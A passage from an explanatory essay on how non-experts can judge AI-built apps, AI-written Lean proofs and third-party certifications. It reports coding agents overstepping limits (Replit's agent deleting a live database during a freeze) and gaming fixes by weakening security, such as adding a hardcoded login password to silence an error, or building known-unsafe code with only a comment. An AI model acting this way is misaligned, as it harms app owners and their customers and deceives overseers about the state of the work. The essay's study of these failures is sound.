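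Replit responded by separating the test and live databases, a change that was in beta that month according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. It also improved its rollback system, gave the agent access to the documentation, and promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Replit's current documentation describes test and live databases running on separate systems, but warns that publishing some kinds of database change can still cause data loss without careful planning.

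Backups also help only if the owner notices the damage in time, which means within a week if the service keeps copies for only a week. In SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production*, Lemkin describes a later app, a calculator for company valuations, with a rounding error that made some results wrong by 37%. The error took three weeks to find because it affected only certain deals. If a fault that hard to notice had been altering stored records, every copy from the past week would have contained the damage. The agent must also be unable to delete the copies, and the owner should practise restoring one, which takes no more skill than counting the bookings afterwards.

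Lemkin's contacts app never launched. According to the same post, its login system had also leaked data, and a rollback cannot undo a leak.

### Two customers and a missing rule

Lovable is another service that builds apps from plain-language descriptions. Many of its apps store their data with Supabase, a database company, and a visitor's browser requests data directly from the database. The database therefore has to control access itself, which it does through row-level security. Lovable defines this as rules that determine which users can see or change each row of data.

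Suppose Ana and Ben have both booked repairs at the bicycle shop, and the bookings table has a row for each customer that includes their phone number. When Ana signs in, the page requests only her booking. The right rule would let customers read only their own rows.

| Rule in the database | What Ana's page shows | What the database would release to Ana | Result if a scanner checks only that a rule exists |
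|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Ana's booking | Ana's and Ben's rows | Fail |
| Anyone may read every row | Ana's booking | Ana's and Ben's rows | Pass |
| Customers may read only their own rows | Ana's booking | Ana's row | Pass |

The page looks the same in all three cases. The owner could create two test accounts, sign in as each customer and see nothing wrong, because the page never requests the other customer's row. The fault only matters when somebody requests data that the page does not.

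In March 2025, Matt Palmer found this kind of fault on Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turns LinkedIn profiles into websites. The fault exposed about 500 users' email addresses. Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then scanned 1,645 projects from a showcase of Lovable sites. Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* reports that they found inadequate rules on 303 endpoints (addresses where a program can request data) in 170 of the projects, or 10.3%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys, which work like passwords for paid online services.

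The scan covered only home pages and nothing that required a login, so it may well have missed faults in other projects. Showcase projects are also not a random sample, so the 10.3% does not measure how common the fault was among Lovable apps in general.

Palmer and Low both worked for Replit, which competes with Lovable. Palmer said so in the first email to Lovable, but Goldman would still count this as an interest that a novice should consider. The official US entry, NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), adds little independent support because it cites Palmer's posts. It also links to a post by another engineer. According to Palmer, this engineer worked at Palantir and found the same fault independently in April. The strongest support came from Lovable, after it had built a scanner.

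### A scanner that looked for a rule

Lovable added a security scan on 24 April 2025. Palmer says the scan checked only whether a rule existed, so it would have passed the second case in the table. If that result stopped the site's owner from asking someone to look at the site, the owner would have been better off without the scan. A month later, Palmer retested Linkable, which a Lovable employee maintained. The data was still readable, and Palmer could add a record marked as paid without paying.

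Lovable replied publicly in June with *Secure Vibe Coding* (2025), which described the scan as a Supabase tool that highlights potential security problems, but acknowledged that "sometimes incorrect database security setups slip through". It announced a second tool, an AI reviewer that reads the whole app. Lovable also disputes the official vulnerability record, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the entry in a Spanish database, rates the fault 9.3 out of 10 and still noted the dispute when last updated in April 2026.

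The scanner has improved since then. In June 2026, Lovable (2026) began running a 10-to-15-second check whenever someone publishes an app. According to its current documentation, the check flags database tables with no rules and rules that let everyone in, so the second case in the table should now fail. Other wrong rules are harder to detect. A rule that lets any signed-in user read every row is right for a staff calendar but wrong for customers' phone numbers, so a scanner can't identify the error without information about what the owner intended.

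The automatic check does not read the app's own code. A deeper scan does, but somebody usually has to start or schedule it. Lovable's *Security view* explains that "No issues found" means only that the last scan found nothing, and that no scanner catches every risk. Users can publish an app with critical findings still open unless their workspace blocks this. Lovable describes these limits clearly, but an owner who sees a clean result has little reason to read about them.

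### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted wide attention in January 2026. Its founder announced on X, "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook." The security firm Wiz looked at the site on 31 January and within minutes found that anyone could read and change its entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists what was exposed:

- 1.5 million keys that could be used to take over the agents' accounts
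- about 35,000 email addresses
- private messages between agents, some containing keys to their owners' accounts with OpenAI

The missing protection was again row-level security, and Wiz traced the fault to a single setting. The founder could see agents posting, voting and signing up, but all of that would have looked the same with the right setting, so even trying every button on the site would not have revealed the problem.

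The repair was just as hard to judge from the screen, and without Wiz the founder would have had no obvious way of knowing that the first three fixes were incomplete. The first two protected the private data that Wiz had reported, but strangers could still edit posts. After the third, Wiz found more exposed tables, one of which held another 29,631 email addresses. The fourth fix came just under three hours after the first report. Wiz sells security tools, including a scanner that Lovable's customers can connect to their apps, so it benefits from stories like this one. But another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently.

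### How common such faults are

Three incidents that made the news can't show how often such apps are unsafe. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 apps from GitHub, a site where people publish code. Each app showed signs of having been built with one of two AI tools, Claude Code or Lovable. An AI had made the first contribution to each project, at least 90% of all later contributions, and at least 90% of the lines of code. The researchers then randomly sampled 200 of the 984 web apps that were live on the internet.

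Two AI agents, each working with two different sets of security instructions, examined every app and produced 11,150 reports of possible faults. After the researchers merged the duplicates, 2,125 remained. Another agent tested whether each fault could be exploited and kept 1,287. Two of the researchers then reviewed these independently and confirmed 1,186. Two outside security experts, who had not seen the reports, examined 20 of the apps for faults the process had missed and found none.

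Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed fault. Allowing for sampling error, the true share among apps like these is probably between 86% and 94%. The researchers rated about two thirds of the faults as critical or high severity. The most common type, found in 64% of the apps, was broken access control, which is the failure to limit who can see or do what.

These figures are much higher than Palmer's 10.3%, but Palmer looked from outside for one type of fault, while Deng and colleagues read the code for all types. Their study had no comparison group of apps written by people, so it does not show that AI made the apps less safe. It also did not check who built the apps. Claude Code is popular with programmers, so some of the builders could probably have read the code.

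If most apps have faults, passing a scan is weak evidence that an app is safe. Suppose 910 of 1,000 apps are faulty, and a scanner misses half of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. It passes 455 faulty apps and about 86 sound ones, so 84% of the apps that pass are faulty. To get that share below 10%, the scanner could miss only about 1% of the faulty apps. This calculation counts minor and serious faults alike, and a scan that catches the worst faults is still worth running.

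A quick scan that reads only an app's settings and its list of outside packages would also probably miss most of the faults Deng and colleagues found. They placed only 135 of the 1,186 faults in an app's configuration and the other 89% in its code, though they may have counted some database rules as code.

### Why the owner doesn't see them

Deng and colleagues also traced the cause of each fault. More than half (658) arose because the agent did not apply a security requirement that the user had not mentioned, such as storing passwords in scrambled form. A user who has never heard of such a requirement will not ask for it, and the app works without it.

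Another 174 faults came from designs meant for a demonstration. One app stored secret login tokens in the visitor's browser with only a trivial disguise, and a comment in the code marked this as being for a demo. In 50 cases the agent had left a note to finish something later, and nobody did. One login page looked up the email address and let the person in without checking the password, because the agent had put off writing that step. The owner could have found this fault by typing a wrong password, but would never have noticed it while using the right one.

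A further 100 faults arose when the agent fixed a visible problem by weakening a protection. In one app the login service kept producing an error, so the agent added a second way to log in, with a fixed password written into the code. The error went away, and the user presumably thought the login was fixed. This is a problem for the advice to test an app by using it, because owners who report every error they see will get an app with fewer visible errors, but some of the repairs may open security holes they can't see.

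### Asking for an app that is "ready for production"

To find out what might prevent such faults, Deng and colleagues chose 70 of them, restored each project to its state before the fault appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. In the baseline condition, the agent used GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, and received a short request of the kind a non-expert might write. They changed one thing in each of the other conditions. None of the requests mentioned the fault, and each condition had 210 runs.

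| Condition | Runs in which the fault came back |
|---|---|
| Short non-expert request | 25.7% |
| Same request, plus "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Same request, with a set of security instructions installed | 11.9% |
| Same request, plus "write well-structured code" | 22.9% |
| Same request, plus "review your changes" | 23.8% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Short request, weaker model | 39.5% |
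| Short request, stronger model | 26.2% |

Adding a few words that anyone could write cut the rate by more than half. Asking the agent to review its own changes made little difference. The detailed technical request did worst, apparently because the agent followed it literally and used less of its own judgment about security. Users who copy technical instructions they don't understand may therefore make their apps less safe.

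The experiment tested only whether one known fault returned, so 11% is not the chance that an app is unsafe. When the researchers repeated a task three times under identical conditions, 22% of cases gave a mix of safe and unsafe results.

In 90 of the 434 runs in which a fault came back, the agent had recognised the risk and built the unsafe version anyway. It often left a warning, a recommendation or a comment in the code instead of fixing the problem. A comment may be enough for a programmer who reviews the code, but a non-expert user will probably never open the file. Deng and colleagues suggest that an unresolved risk should stop the agent from finishing the task.

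### Who is responsible when the owner can't check

Lovable holds that customers are responsible for their own data. This position has some merit, because the customer decides what information to collect and is the only one who knows who should see it. Lovable cannot tell from a table of names whether it is a public list of race winners or a private list of patients.

But the owner can only take responsibility for a database rule if they know it exists. Lovable's June 2026 announcement told people building apps alone, "You don't need to know what RLS policies are", meaning the row-level security rules. Its documentation says, "You are still responsible for your app's security." Each statement is defensible separately, but together they leave people responsible for something they have been told they don't need to understand. Deng and colleagues call this a mismatch between responsibility and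 capability. They attribute 72 of the faults to security steps that the agent left to the user. In one case, the agent exported database backups containing people's names and email addresses, assuming the user would keep them private, but the user published them with the rest of the project.

The people whose data is in the database are in an even weaker position. Ana and Ben never agreed to Lovable's terms, and they know even less about the site than its owner does.

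It seems more sensible to give each task to whoever can do it. The platform can set safe defaults, as both Palmer and Wiz recommend. If a new table releases no data until someone writes a rule for it, a forgotten rule that would otherwise go unseen leaves the page empty, and the owner will notice and complain. The agent must then write the right rule, though, and not give everyone access just to stop the complaint.

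The owner can say in plain words who should see what, ask for a production-ready app, and collect as little personal data as possible. Lovable also suggests a professional review for apps that handle sensitive data. SaaStr's *What They Don’t Tell You About AI-Assisted Development* puts the typical price of a security audit at $5,000 to $15,000, probably more than a bicycle shop would spend on a booking page. SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* notes that established website services such as Shopify have hundreds of engineers working on security. The owner might do better to take bookings through such a service and let the agent build only the pages that hold no customer data.

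## Machine-checked proofs that no one reads in full

A formal proof can rule out a whole class of faults on every possible input, whereas a security scan or audit can only report the faults it finds. A computer can check each step of the proof. AI models now write proofs too long for anyone to read, so experts rely on work they have not examined, much as the shop owner does.

The best-known example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026 and found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that it sets the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code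 in a language called Lean, but no paper for colleagues to referee. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than 23 years of full-time work to read the code. The people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof as correct the next day.

### What a reader has to trust

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice this takes a proof assistant such as Lean, software in which people or AI models write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check.

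The statement sets out what the proof establishes. Lean's shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary notation, it is that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2

where ζ is the zeta function and Re(s) is the real part of s. The function is already known to be zero at −2, −4 and so on, so the hypothesis leaves those points out.

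What this line claims depends on the definitions behind it. If Mathlib's ζ were some other function, the same symbols would make a different claim. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they built the theory of these functions and the formal statement. An outsider may find it odd that Mathlib gives ζ a value at s = 1, where the actual function is infinite. Lean requires a function to have a value at every input, and the statement excludes that point. Mathlib also contains proofs of familiar facts about its ζ, such as ζ(0) = −1/2, and a wrong definition would be unlikely to satisfy many of them.

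Axioms are assumptions that a proof may use without proving them. Lean has three standard ones, but a user can add more. A cheat could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and "prove" it in one line, so somebody has to list every axiom the proof relies on.

The kernel is a small program that checks every step. Suppose the claim is that 2 + 2 = 4, and that the definition of addition consists of two rules: a + 0 = a, and a + next(b) = next(a + b), where next(b) is the number after b. The proof runs

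2 + 2 = next(2 + 1) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)) = 4

and the kernel confirms that each step applies a rule correctly. It does the same for a proof with millions of steps. Whoever wrote the steps, and however they found them, the kernel rejects the proof if one of them does not follow.

Someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true can therefore ignore nearly all of the 17 million lines. They have to trust one short statement, the definitions it uses, three axioms and a small checker.

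### What the communities checked

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four checks. They follow four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published nine days earlier to explain how far to trust claims that a proof has been checked in Lean.

Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement as part of Mathlib. Dozens of people then compiled the code. Lean processed every file without an error, and everyone got the same exported proof.

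The communities then made sure that the code proved the right statement, since a theorem in a library of 17 million lines could have the right name but say something else. They wrote a separate file containing only the hypothesis, built on Mathlib alone, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.

Finally, they ran the exported proof through Lean's kernel and several other checkers, some written by outside programmers in different programming languages. The export is data that is never executed, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere with the checks.

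The extra checkers matter because a kernel, like any software, can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked to. A bug in one checker would probably not be in another, but the checkers all apply the same logic, so a flaw in that logic could get past them all. Two of the checkers, including one that Breitner wrote, address this with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes that set theory is sound, as most of mathematics already does.

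### Rubinstein's checks and the shorter proof

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check, run on servers at the University of Waterloo, of all five theorems in the release. These include the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. All 175,187 files compiled and passed Lean's kernel, and the theorems used only the three standard axioms. A second kernel, written by a different programmer, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend.

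Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company whose model had helped to find the proof. Ordinary programs produced the verdicts, so the checks did not rely on the agent's opinion of the proof. Relying on that opinion would have been a serious weakness, because a model tends to accept its own mistakes. Rubinstein published the scripts and a dated log so that others could repeat the work. Andrew Sutherland at MIT also ran separate checks and published the results.

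On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. It passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day, including a five-hour run in which six kernels accepted it. The shorter version has 794 files instead of 175,187, so it is much easier to check on an ordinary budget. Sernau's group also released an edition meant to be easier to read, which is about four times as long.

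A checked proof also need not explain why its result is true. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of AI models from three companies. The 22 November version reduced the hypothesis to thirteen further claims and relied on the Lean code for them, proving none outright. Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before they had a full explanation.

### Which checks an outsider can repeat

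| Check | What it rules out | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| The statement says what Riemann meant | A proof of something else | Someone who knows number theory and reads Lean |
| Every file compiles | Broken or missing parts | Anyone with a powerful enough computer |
| The theorem matches Mathlib's statement | An altered statement | Anyone who can run the comparison tool |
| Only standard axioms appear | A hidden assumption | Anyone who can run the command |
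| Several checkers accept the proof | A false step, or a bug in one checker | Anyone who can run the checkers |

Not everyone has a computer that can run these checks. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. But the checks require equipment and patience more than mathematical knowledge. People who can't run them still have some reason to trust the proof if many others have run them. In Goldman's terms, each person who compiled the proof was another witness, because their computer would have reported an error if there had been one.

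A person has to check the statement, because no program can determine what a mathematician meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it.

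A statement that claims too little is more dangerous than one that claims too much, because the error tends to be harder to notice. If the file covered only the case where a, b and c are the same positive number, the proof would be trivial, and the kernel would accept it.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code attached. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary instead. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who assumed it did would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

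Some statements are also too long to vet quickly. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already had the definitions. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. Xena describes the proof's existence as the best evidence that the definitions are right. It is some evidence, because omitting a group from the list would make the theorem false. But defining an entry too broadly would only make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof would not reveal that mistake.

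### Proofs about software

In a proof about software, the specification serves as the statement. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is ready-made code that other programs use, for example to unpack compressed files.

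The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Claude had to prove that the crash could never happen, and a proof assistant called Rocq checked the result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope. For each test program, the proved property is roughly this:

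The program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. This holds when it runs as a single thread on a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, with a fixed amount of memory.

A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for the purpose, and attackers can often exploit it. An assertion is a condition the programmer wrote into the code and expected always to be true. A single thread does one thing at a time. RISC-V is a processor design that most phones and laptops don't use.

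Within those limits, the guarantee is far stronger than any test. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so random testing could never cover a noticeable share of them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that during this work Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One of them, in the widely used library libexpat, let data overflow its allotted memory.

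A shop owner who reads that a library is "formally verified" could easily take this to mean much more.

| What the owner might conclude | Why it does not follow |
|---|---|
| The library gives correct results | A photo tool that returned a black picture every time would still exit normally |
| It keeps customers' data private | Sending a file to the wrong person is not a crash |
| The booking site cannot crash | The proof covers a test program, and the site may use the library differently |
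| The owner's copy is covered | Claude changed some libraries before proving anything about them |

The first row has exceptions, since the proof also covers any assertion a fuzz test contains about the result, such as that a file is unchanged after compression and unpacking. No exception to the second row is of real use to the owner. The Lovable and Moltbook sites were running normally while they exposed their data to strangers.

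The specification also omits anything missing from the model of the computer. OpenNET lists gaps involving multiple threads, code that loads while a program is running, and faulty hardware. *who watches the watchers* describes a similar gap in lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents built in Lean and proved correct. A later search found a bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program ran on. The proof was based on the assumption that this software worked correctly.

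Proofs can cover more ambitious properties. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues used AI agents to prove security properties of code from the messaging service Signal. One property, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people still have to trust. Those lines, about the length of a few books, contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. The proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

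### A sorting program that loses everything

Specifications can fall short even for very simple programs. Suppose the owner wants a program that sorts a list of prices, and an agent proves that no price in the program's output is ever smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order, so the proof is valid and the kernel accepts it.

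The obvious fixes also leave gaps. Each specification below allows the wrong output shown next to it when the input is 5, 2, 9, 2.

| Specification | Wrong output it permits |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | (empty list) |
| It is in order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| As above, and every price in either list is also in the other | 2, 5, 9, 9 |
| It is in order, and each price appears as often as in the input | None |

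The last version is the right one. Writing count(v, L) for the number of times v appears in list L, it requires that

out₁ ≤ out₂ ≤ … ≤ outₖ, and count(v, out) = count(v, in) for every v

Only 2, 2, 5, 9 satisfies both conditions. The first specification is accurate but omits a condition, and a person reading "the output is in order" would probably accept it. The marketing staff in Virk and Liu's study found omissions the hardest kind of fault to notice.

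Even the complete version doesn't fully determine the order when the list contains bookings instead of prices. If Ana and Ben both book nine o'clock, sorting by time allows either to come first, but the owner may have assumed that whoever booked first would be listed first.

### From what a user wants to a specification

Now that AI models can write the proofs, the hard part is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic developer's report that Claude had translated a software package into Lean and produced 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that this does not show that the code is correct, because the proof covers only a description of the program and a specification that the model wrote itself. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an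 interest in saying that choosing what to prove needs care, but the sorting example suggests that they are right.

One way around the problem is to take the specification from something that already exists. Anthropic and Theorem converted existing fuzz tests into specifications. For a compression program inside Linux, they used the published standard for the file format. They also had an AI write a program that runs part of the Python language, and proved that it followed a formal description of Python. To check whether that description was accurate, they ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new program and standard Python. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases. According to OpenNET, the remaining differences, about 850, were all known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed them because it compared the program only with the description. The shop owner could rarely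 use this method, since no standard or earlier program defines how the shop wants its bookings handled.

Where no such source exists, someone has to approve a specification written for the purpose. Chaudhuri and colleagues used an agent that wrote specifications under human guidance. They accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a simpler aid. The company placed the English theorems from its research paper beside the Lean versions and found that this made them much easier to review. It also discovered that one of its privacy claims, in 30 pages of mathematics, was slightly too strong. Succinct found that the statements and definitions people must trust were harder to write than the proofs.

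These reviewers knew the subject and could read both columns, but a non-expert could read only the English and would not know whether the Lean matched it. If one AI model wrote both columns, it might misinterpret the request and repeat the mistake in each. A second model could translate the Lean back into English without seeing the original request. That would make a mismatch easier to spot, although two models can misinterpret something in the same way.

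Questions about rules may work better, such as asking the owner whether an item may ever disappear from a sorted list. Barnaby and colleagues' tool asked a similar question about how to treat repeated rows. The students who tried it did well, but there still seems to be no good evidence on whether laypeople can confirm a formal specification this way.

A tool could also search for a bad result that the specification permits and show it to the owner. For example, if the specification permitted an empty list as the sorted version of twenty bookings, the owner would immediately reject it. This would confirm the owner's intent through example outputs but, unlike APEL, would not need to start from a faulty candidate program.

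The most useful specification for the booking site might be that no request, whether from the page or elsewhere, can give one customer another customer's details. The owner can understand that sentence, and a proof of it would cover the kind of request that clicking through Moltbook would not have revealed. An expert would still have to check that the formal version uses "customer" and "details" in their ordinary sense and includes the live database's settings.

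## Seals and labels that say a third party has checked

Someone who cannot judge a diff, an action record or a specification can still recognise a label showing that an expert has checked the work. This is quick and takes no technical skill, but the label looks the same whether the expert spent five minutes on the check or a week.

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied such a label in a first-year economics course at a UK university. The course has two halves, each worth 50 marks in the final exam. In 2024/25, the macroeconomics lecturer used Google's NotebookLM, a tool that works from documents the user uploads, to turn each week's slides and readings into a ten-minute podcast, a list of common questions and a study guide with a quiz. The teaching assistant who ran the tutorials compared everything with the course materials and regenerated anything vague or off target.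 Students then received the checked versions, labelled "AI-generated and academically verified". The microeconomics half had no such materials, and neither half had any the year before.

| | Average mark, 2023/24 → 2024/25 | Students below 30 marks (of 85) |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics (AI materials in 2024/25) | 34.1 → 34.9 | 20 → 9 |
| Microeconomics (no AI materials) | 35.9 → 34.3 | 6 → 16 |

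The macroeconomics marks held steady, rising by 0.73, while the others fell by 1.61. Dang and Nguyen take the difference, 2.34 marks, as the benefit. About three quarters of it went to the weakest fifth of students. Without the eight weakest students from 2023/24, the average benefit drops to 1.41 marks, which could be due to chance. The change in the number of students below 30 is more robust. That mark corresponds to a degree class that many employers require.

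These results are weak evidence about the label itself, because no group received the same materials unchecked or unlabelled. Podcasts and quizzes might have helped weaker students anyway. Students may also have moved revision time from microeconomics to macroeconomics, which would explain why microeconomics marks fell.

### How students used the label

A research assistant interviewed or gathered feedback from 36 of the students. Many had expected the AI to make things up, and the label persuaded them to use the materials. One said that after learning about the check, "I relaxed and actually learned." They trusted the teaching assistant, whom they knew from tutorials, so a label with a stranger's name might not have worked as well.

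Dang and Nguyen conclude that the label did not end students' scrutiny. Their best example is a student who said the label made them more critical, but who also said they had stopped asking whether the material was right and started asking about its depth. That may be a good way to study economics, but it leaves the teaching assistant as the only person looking for errors. Dang and Nguyen do not report how many errors the teaching assistant missed, so the study cannot show whether the students were right to check less.

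Dang and Nguyen also warn that a label can keep reassuring people after the checking behind it has become cursory. Producing and checking a week's materials took about 30 minutes, most of it spent on checking. If the department asked for four times as much material in the same hours, the assistant would have seven and a half minutes per set, less than the length of the podcast. The label would not change, and students who had learned to rely on it would have little reason to start checking. A new version of the AI model could cause the same problem by making different kinds of mistakes from those the assistant has learned to look for. Dang and Nguyen recommend a log of who checked what and when.

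### Services that buyers cannot judge afterwards

Economists call a product or service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Darby and Karni introduced the idea in 1973. A patient who has had an appendix removed may feel the same afterwards whether or not the operation was necessary. The security of a booking site is similar, because the bicycle shop's owner may never learn of a leak.

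In 2006, Dulleck and Kerschbamer worked out when a market can keep the sellers of such services honest. One condition is that either the customer can verify what the seller did or the seller is liable for doing too little. The shop owner cannot verify an agent's security work, and Lovable's terms make customers responsible for their own data, so the owner has to depend on a certifier.

But certification is a credence good too, because an owner who cannot tell whether a site is secure also cannot tell whether the certifier inspected it thoroughly or merely signed off. Whether a certificate is worth anything therefore depends heavily on what the certifier gains by being thorough.

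### Changing who pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied third-party audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories that are likely to pollute heavily must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one would cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

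The researchers put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

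Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 6%. The false acceptance rate under the old rules must have been higher than 29%, because it is a share of only the readings that were really over the limit. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had good reason to respond because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for serious violations.

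Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules. The same people with the same training gave different reports depending on who hired them and whether anyone might repeat their measurements, so a certifier's qualifications are weak evidence that its certificates are accurate. The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody knows which mattered most. They did find some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

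### Websites with a privacy seal

In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals meant to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, asked whether, among about half a million popular sites, those with a seal were more trustworthy than those without one. Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up for their mailing lists to count the resulting junk mail and installed their downloads to look for spyware.

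| | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 50 of 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 13,148 of 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 3 of 287 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 13,196 of 529,094 | 2.5% |

Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a seal should raise a visitor's trust only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

The counts in the table show that about 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy sites carried the TRUSTe seal. Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to carry it, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing it. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the sites with the most to hide are the most eager to get a seal and a lax certifier approves them. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. From January 2003 it received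 3,416 complaints about its members and concluded that none required any member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes before being certified. TRUSTe's privacy seal also did not restrict junk mail or bundled spyware, so a site could meet its standard and fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that visitors took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. If so, a seal could mislead people even when the certifier had applied its rules correctly.

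BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, so payment by the checked party does not always make a certificate unreliable. It examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local business bureau and have a record of handling complaints well. But its better result rests on three untrustworthy sites and could be due to chance. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimate was in the opposite direction, though not statistically significant. BBBOnLine's checks were also slow, and it had issued only 631 privacy certificates when it closed the programme to new applicants.

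Some of TRUSTe's seals were also out of date, and visitors had no way to tell which. In 2014 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual rechecks between 2006 and January 2013, while its website stated that every certified company was rechecked every year. If membership stayed near the 1,554 sites Edelman counted in January 2006, that is about one recheck in ten. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), TRUSTe paid $200,000 and did not admit wrongdoing. The following March, the FTC (2015) approved a final order that prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies.

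### A certificate for AI agents

Similar schemes now exist for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025, having raised $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for agents (Fortune, 2025). Its standard is called AIUC-1.

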